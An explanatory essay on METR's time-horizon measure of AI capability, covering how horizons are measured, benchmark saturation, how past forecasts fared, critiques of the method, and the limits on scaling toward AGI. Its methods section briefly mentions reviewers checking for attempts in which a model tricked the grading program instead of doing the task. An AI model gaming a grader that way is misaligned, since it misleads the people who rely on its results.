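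## Measured AI capability trends and how their forecasts fared

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress by what models can do instead of by the effective compute behind them. Its measure, the time horizon, is expressed in hours of human work. The growth of the time horizon has become the best-known capability trend in AI, and it has been fast enough that several forecasts based on it can already be checked against what happened.

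### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks whose results a program can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original set, which combined 66 short new tasks with two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

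Next, METR measures how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where no reliable time exists, a researcher or outside expert estimates one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set have estimated times.

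The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the success rate $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

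$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This is a logistic curve that falls as tasks get longer, and the slope $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The time horizon for any other success rate $p$ is $h(1/p-1)^{1/\beta}$. For 80%, it is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A curve with a slope of about 0.6 fits both figures. It also puts the model's chance of success on a 120-hour task at 20%, although no task in the set was longer than 30 hours.

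AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not the time an AI works on its own.

### Seven months per doubling, then less than four

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from about a second for OpenAI's GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Extending that exponential gave a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030.

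METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and recent growth looked faster:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
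| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly change, because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the choice of tasks alone changed the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

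| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

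The first five rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the final jump is probably somewhat larger than it looks.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published new measurements, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

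### What saturation does to a trend line

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few remained.

The fitted curve shows why the estimate then becomes unstable. Solving it for the horizon gives

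$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the longest tasks take 20 hours and the slope is 0.6, a model that passes 60% of them has a horizon of about 39 hours. At 70% the horizon is about 82 hours, and at 80% it is about 200 hours. With ten such tasks, passing eight instead of six would multiply the measured horizon by five. This is also why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down. David Rein of METR, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

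Benchmarks that report a percentage saturate more visibly. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved its last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

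Scores rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, a rate that would have taken them past 100% in October. From now on the curve will be flat however much better AI gets at mathematics. An S-curve fitted to these scores will level off near 100% because that is the highest score the test allows.

Forecasters can remove the ceiling on test scores by plotting the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of problems solved, because it has no upper limit. On that scale, Tier 4 scores rose from −2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months. But 3.7 corresponds to a score of 97.6%, or one wrong answer in about forty problems. With two wrong answers the value would be 3.0, and with none it would be infinite. Forecasters can therefore tell from a saturated test that a model is above a certain level, but very little about how far above it is.

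METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years, so its tests are likely to saturate within a few years if the trend continues. Researchers then need a harder test, so a long trend line joins results from several tests. Each join can change the slope, as the January revision did.

### Forecasts that were too low

METR's own extrapolation from March 2025 was the first to fall behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. At a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached eight hours by November 2026, but it was about 40, a level the extrapolation did not reach until spring 2028. Kwa and colleagues had mentioned that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had only about six models to judge by. With a four-month doubling time, they would have forecast 38 hours for November 2026.

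For AI capabilities, as for fusion, the recent record gave better forecasts than the longer one, though it showed a speed-up in AI and a slowdown in fusion. In the cost back-tests, however, longer records gave better forecasts.

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. Weeks later METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, half her median, with more than ten months left in the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The November figure is at about her 80th percentile, so her range only just covered it.

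*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that growth could be about to level off. It fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and found that the turning point had passed on 6 June 2025. The leading model at that date, o3, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half on the old task set. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

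METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, more than six weeks before the paper appeared. That measurement alone was too noisy to show whether horizons had passed the ceiling, but Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

The curve went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the horizon's logarithm. In minutes, the horizons of models from 2019 to 2023 are all close to zero, so the fit depends mostly on the last few points. Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they admit that the comparison is unfair because METR didn't fit its curve to minimise that error. They also tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

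Their second model multiplied two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattened. That trend gives a time horizon of about six hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They did not claim to have a rigorous forecast, and they accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible. They may still be right that growth needs a new breakthrough whenever an old one is used up, but their data could not show when one would be used up. For the same reason, METR does not fit S-curves to its data.

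### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates* (2025) recounts reasonably compelling arguments that a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. METR did not measure a horizon above eight hours until six months later.

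*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. In a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), commenters compared the scenario with that summer's results. One read its curve as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon that summer was 25 minutes, and by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had reached only a little over an hour, nearly two doublings short. Another commenter noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August 2025. The best score was 75%.

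Cotra's revised forecast may prove too high as well. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those in METR's set. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in November would grow to a little over 50 hours by New Year. The new tasks are more open-ended, however, so she may still be right about the old kind.

Forecasts erred in both directions, though the larger and better-documented errors underestimated progress. The low forecasts assumed that progress would continue at its long-run pace or level off. Two of the high forecasts assumed a sudden jump or ever-shorter doubling times. Assuming steady growth at the pace since 2024 would have been more accurate than any of them, but nobody could have known in early 2025 that the new pace would last.

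### Which curves predict unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) back-tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability: METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; a combination of several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath; and a measure from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

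The researchers moved the cut-off forward one model at a time and refitted the curves at each step. The earliest cut-off for time horizons was January 2024. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors on models released within six months of the cut-off.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, a setting companies have not trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

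In the test, a change of pace in 2024 did better for time horizons than either steady doubling since 2023 or continuous acceleration. But other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

The two-line forecast was also of limited use when the change began, because fitting the second line requires results from several reasoning models. The method can therefore follow a change of pace but not predict one. The Lindy rule had a similar problem, since its answer depended on whether reasoning models began a new trend. None of Epoch AI's eight curves was an S-curve, so its test cannot show whether an S-curve would have forecast better.

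The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This makes both fields easy to train on with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

### When the horizon would reach a month

METR's threshold of 167 hours shows how the forecast date depends on the starting point and the pace. From 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement in May 2026, to 167 hours is a factor of 10.4, or

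$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

doublings. That takes about 14 months at a four-month doubling time and 24 months at seven. Taking a working week as 40 hours, the November figure leaves about 2.1 doublings. These take about seven months at the newest pace, eight at four months each and 14 at seven.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
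| 16 hours, May 2026 | May 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | July 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 |

The two starting points give nearly the same date at the shorter doubling times, because the horizon grew between them almost as fast as a four-month doubling time implies. Even the latest date in the table is about two years earlier than 2030, the date METR calculated in 2025.

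An 80% success rate would take longer to reach. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, the 80% horizon is now about four hours and needs 5.4 more doublings to reach the target. At the newest pace, that would take about 19 months, until the middle of 2028. The ratio is uncertain because METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double its estimates of the 80% horizon for recent models. That would bring the date forward by one doubling time, or about 3.5 months.

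### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics say METR's chart depends on very few long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A METR author, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made about the fewest tasks it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had to build longer tasks as AI improved, and in November it added some.

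The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise biases the 50% horizon of the strongest models upward, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated.

Leaving out people's failed attempts biases the result the other way. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person longer than six hours, but METR ignores the attempt. METR replies that people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. The effects of these and other choices are substantial:

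| Change to METR's method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most |

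The first figure comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the others come from METR's March note. METR also tried counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

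An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, overestimating every horizon by 40% makes the forecast date less than two months too early. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried.

This supports METR's main reply. A researcher who worked on the 2025 paper, writing for METR (2026) in January, argued that the slope was the important number and the exact horizon of any one model was not. Task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in them hardly change the slope. But he also passed on a colleague's warning that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias, which would arise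 if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty. They analysed 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming how difficulty depends on human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Leading models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in that period probably overstates how much they improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, and the fastest growth came after the easy range.

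### Clean tasks, half success and very long projects

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and are graded by a program. Real work often has none of these features. METR agrees, and its studies found that AI did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. They also found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If a skill that far behind improves at the same speed, it lags by five to seven doublings, or roughly a year and a half to two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

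Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's.

METR's new measurements include some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). These results give forecasters a second measure to follow, but there are no earlier results from which to project a trend.

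The 50% success rate is also low for most practical purposes. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always passed about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the success rate is above 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar speed to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar speeds to each other. It cannot test this, because measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, nearly all free of errors.

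The idea of a time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is an hour's work that people can't usefully divide, but they nearly always split a year-long software project among a team. Cotra suggests that many long projects are mostly chains of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size by managing copies of itself, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. METR's author raises the related problem that a three-year horizon could mean an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. None of the tasks in METR's set at the time involved working with other people.

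## Whether AI's path is known, and what could stop the trend

If the time horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will reach a working month in 2027. A forecaster who extends the trend further, to AI that can do most jobs, has to decide whether anybody knows how to sustain it. Some researchers think today's methods, scaled up, are already a technical path to such AI, while others think general intelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet.

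### What scaling can already do

The case for a known path is that companies can keep training models with more computation and use reinforcement learning to teach them any skill whose results a program can check. Companies can also hand more of their research to the models, which might find any missing steps.

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, that as far as he can tell, researchers had made no progress in between on any of the supposed obstacles. Companies had simply used more data, computation and reinforcement learning, and the models had become less likely to go wrong at each step of a long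 job.

Small gains of this kind can have sudden effects. If a job has $n$ steps, any mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake at each step is $\varepsilon$, then the chance of finishing is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, while one that goes wrong on 0.1% finishes it 90% of the time. A model's time horizon is the longest job it finishes half the time. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, that job has about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. On this account, the horizon can keep growing without any new ideas as long as error rates keep falling by a steady proportion.

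METR's results only partly fit this account. A model such as GPT-5 fails about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. If its mistakes were random, it would sometimes pass and sometimes fail almost all of them. The tasks it always fails probably need something it lacks, so making fewer mistakes would not be enough to pass them.

More computation and more reinforcement learning therefore look like a technical path for programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check, but they are not yet one for work that only people can judge. Automated research is a way to search for a path, so a chip planner in 2001 would have put its results in a red cell, which marked targets with no known manufacturing solution.

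Even the cause of the 2024 speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that within a few months companies gave models more computation for answering, used more reinforcement learning, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Early in 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours attributed more than two thirds of reasoning models' gains to longer thinking time, which companies could not increase at that rate again without many more chips. By July Wiblin, who works there, thought thinking time had mattered less than people believed. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November, which is evidence against a one-off boost.

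### Researchers who think an idea is missing

The best-known evidence for the sceptics is a survey in a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. About two thirds of respondents worked in universities. The Decoder lists abilities that the panel found lacking, including long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events and causal reasoning.

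Somebody could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030, because the question was about scaling current approaches, not about how soon researchers would find better ones. The panel also finished its work in spring 2025, when the best time horizon was about two hours. Models now complete week-long tasks, which is hard to do without some long-term planning, so the gap in planning has narrowed. According to Wiblin, continual learning, the ability to keep learning from one's work, had not visibly improved by July 2026.

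Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the clearest dated forecast of any sceptic. In October 2025 he said that language models would be obsolete within five years (The Financial News, 2025). He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. In April he called for a new approach to AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), and in July he explained why he thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

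LeCun's latest statement is from Seoul on 12 October, reported in Chinese by Ifeng's *“AI Godfather” Yann LeCun* (2026). He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks the next item in a sequence is easier to predict. Much of AI research consists of programming and mathematics, so language models could speed up the search for their own replacement. LeCun could therefore be right that a new method is needed but wrong to expect a long delay, though his argument is strongest for physical work.

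In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder divided the field's recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now another age of research with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He also suspected that companies choose their training exercises with published tests in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

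By July 2026 Sutskever had told Bloomberg that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had research "worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia will give the company about ten times as much computing power. Nvidia saw the research before it invested, but Safe Superintelligence has not released a notable model or paper, so outsiders cannot check his claim. If he has found the missing idea, it took him months or a few years.

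Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies are paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers for one skill after another. He thinks this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, so he expects AGI in a decade or two. However, a company may find it worthwhile to teach a skill it can sell this year even if a better method makes that training unnecessary in 2029. The spending suggests that companies do not expect such a method within a year or so, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s.

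### Whether a curve without a cause is evidence

Deutsch, who denied that anyone could predict future discoveries, has also said that extending a trend without explaining it amounts to saying "a wizard did it". Critics of AI forecasts make the same complaint about extrapolating company revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026 and was growing at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Wiblin calculates that at this rate it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028, which nobody expects. Anyone who cites the growth as evidence of approaching AGI must therefore decide where it will stop, and can't work that out from the revenue figures.

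Others reply that causal stories are usually incomplete, and that forecasters who rely on them overestimate obstacles, as Gwern and Drexler argued about technology in general. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) points out that reasoning models and tool use came after GPT-4, when some researchers already felt something more was needed. They were right, since new methods did contribute a lot, but the methods arrived soon enough that progress was not delayed.

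This record is short. If a forecaster counts two changes of method since 2012 that came on time, the move to training large models on text and the move to reasoning, then the rule for envelope curves gives a 3/4 chance that the next change comes on time and a 3/5 chance that the next two do. The count is also open to dispute, because whether the trend has ever stopped depends on what the forecaster plots. AI had two "winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and enthusiasm collapsed because the favoured methods had disappointed, but the strength of chess programs shows no obvious break in either period.

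The cause of the curve is more general than any particular method. Several rich companies are competing for the next improvement and budgeting for the search. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling. Chipmakers kept their trend going in much the same way, by paying for several possible solutions at once. Whether AI companies can keep doing this depends on what they can buy.

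### Spending, chips and electricity

Wiblin estimates that the technology industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so investors need roughly that much revenue every year for a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. If investment grew by 50% a year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2030, about a tenth of the present American economy.

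AI companies can use income from each model to help pay for the next, whereas fusion machines earned nothing before they reached the threshold. Anthropic's gross margin on answering queries rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. But a fall in demand could stop the growth in spending long before it reached any physical limit.

The world's AI computing capacity is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Better chips make up part of the difference, and chipmakers can make up more by switching production lines from phones and computers to AI, but they can only do that once. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. Reallocating the rest would allow about one more doubling,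 and further growth would need new factories.

Scarcity has also raised prices. For a decade the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50%. Forecasts that assume computation keeps getting cheaper, as Cotra's did, would have been wrong for those months, although companies still bought much more of it.

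Electricity may limit growth sooner. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice their 2025 use of 485, and that AI would account for three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable. If AI facilities used about 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, that means almost 500 in 2030, or growth of 37% a year. AI chips have been getting about 40% more efficient annually. Together these allow computation to grow by a factor of

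$$1.37 \times 1.40 \approx 1.9$$

a year, well short of tripling. The agency's solar scenarios were too low for years, and this one may be too. But it names specific obstacles, such as delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment. Companies can avoid the grid by building their own gas turbines, if they can get them.

### Data, researchers and AI's share of the work

Sutskever told Patel that the supply of text for training is finite. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of usable public text, and that the largest models would need all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because the model learns from its own attempts. But the method needs problems with checkable answers, and companies now have teams dedicated to writing them. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics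 and programming, but much harder to produce for management or teaching.

The supply of human researchers grows slowly. Chipmakers needed more research effort for each doubling, and AI companies can probably expect something similar. But computer science graduate programmes in the United States have lost 27% of their students in two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard in October 2026. The decline will matter little before the 2030s, because AI companies recruit worldwide and pay very well. By then, they are counting on AI to do more of the research.

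Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code by mid-2026 and over 90% in September. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

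The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months. If it kept rising at that rate on the log-odds scale, it would reach 90% by about February 2027. Under the Lindy rule, a six-month-old trend has roughly even odds of lasting that long. The 90% threshold is equally doubtful, because AI can lead most of the tasks while people still make the few decisions that determine whether the research works.

Wiblin adds that programming is only one part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of staff time at the companies. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the speed-up would come from automating the last and hardest parts.

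### How the curve could bend

Effective compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year from physical computation and threefold a year from algorithms. The following table starts from these rates and shows when the total would have grown by a given factor from December 2026 under four assumptions. In two of them, growth in computation slows to 1.3-fold a year at the end of 2029. In one of those two, algorithmic gains also slow to 1.7-fold a year, because researchers need computation to run the experiments that test new ideas. In the last column, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from now on.

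| Growth still needed | Present pace | Computation slows | Computation and algorithms slow | Algorithms improve twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 100,000-fold | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 100 million-fold | 2034 | 2038 | 2044 | 2032 |

A slowdown at the end of the decade makes no difference if the threshold is close, but delays arrival by ten years if it is far away. So a forecaster who is uncertain about the threshold should give a fairly high probability to the next few years and spread the rest thinly over decades. The speed-up from automated research moves every date by much less than the slowdown moves the distant ones, because computation still grows at its old rate. Automated research would have to speed up progress far more than twofold to bring the distant threshold within three years.

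Companies and governments could also deliberately slow the trend. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

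In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models come every six months and all other work stops during a 90-day wait, each generation would take nine months instead of six. The horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 5.4, and the horizon would reach a working month after about 11 months instead of seven or eight. In practice other work would continue, so the effect would be smaller. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026, about a tenth of one doubling time. Only a much longer pause, or one that applied to every company, would visibly change a forecast for 2030, and whether that happens depends on politics, as solar subsidies did.

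### From measured skill to results

AI's measured ability has improved without a proportional rise in output, even in programming, where AI is strongest. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The two figures fit a simple account. Suppose that writing code was a share $c$ of the work behind a release, that AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and that nothing else changed. Releases then become 1.3 times as frequent if

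$$\frac{c}{2.8} + (1-c) = \frac{1}{1.3}$$

which gives a $c$ of about 0.36. On that assumption, even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. AI may speed up those steps too, but the time horizon does not measure how well it does them.

The work that remains is often messy. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers still struggle to run a real café and a shop, which involves handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. METR's tests also favour AI by comparing it with people who are new to the software. Wiblin thinks that staff who know the software well might do some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the horizon would be ten times too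 long as a guide to replacing those staff. That is 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress at the present pace.

In mathematics, by contrast, results came within weeks of GPT-6 Astra saturating FrontierMath's hardest tier. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

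A proof needs no manufacturing, licensing or change in customers' habits, and a computer can often check it, so AI proofs arrived within weeks of tests showing the ability. In other fields, the delay depends on how much work remains after the part AI does well. A new drug would still need years of trials even if AI designed the molecule in an afternoon.

Revenue shows how far AI has spread through the economy. If OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $200 billion a year, their revenue would equal about 0.2% of world output. Wiblin considers this a good answer to people who called AI useless. But that revenue would not show that general intelligence is near, because the companies could earn that much from programming help alone.

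### How the definition of AGI moves the date

Forecasters use the word AGI for quite different things:

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the mental work people typically can | Over 50% likely before 2028 |
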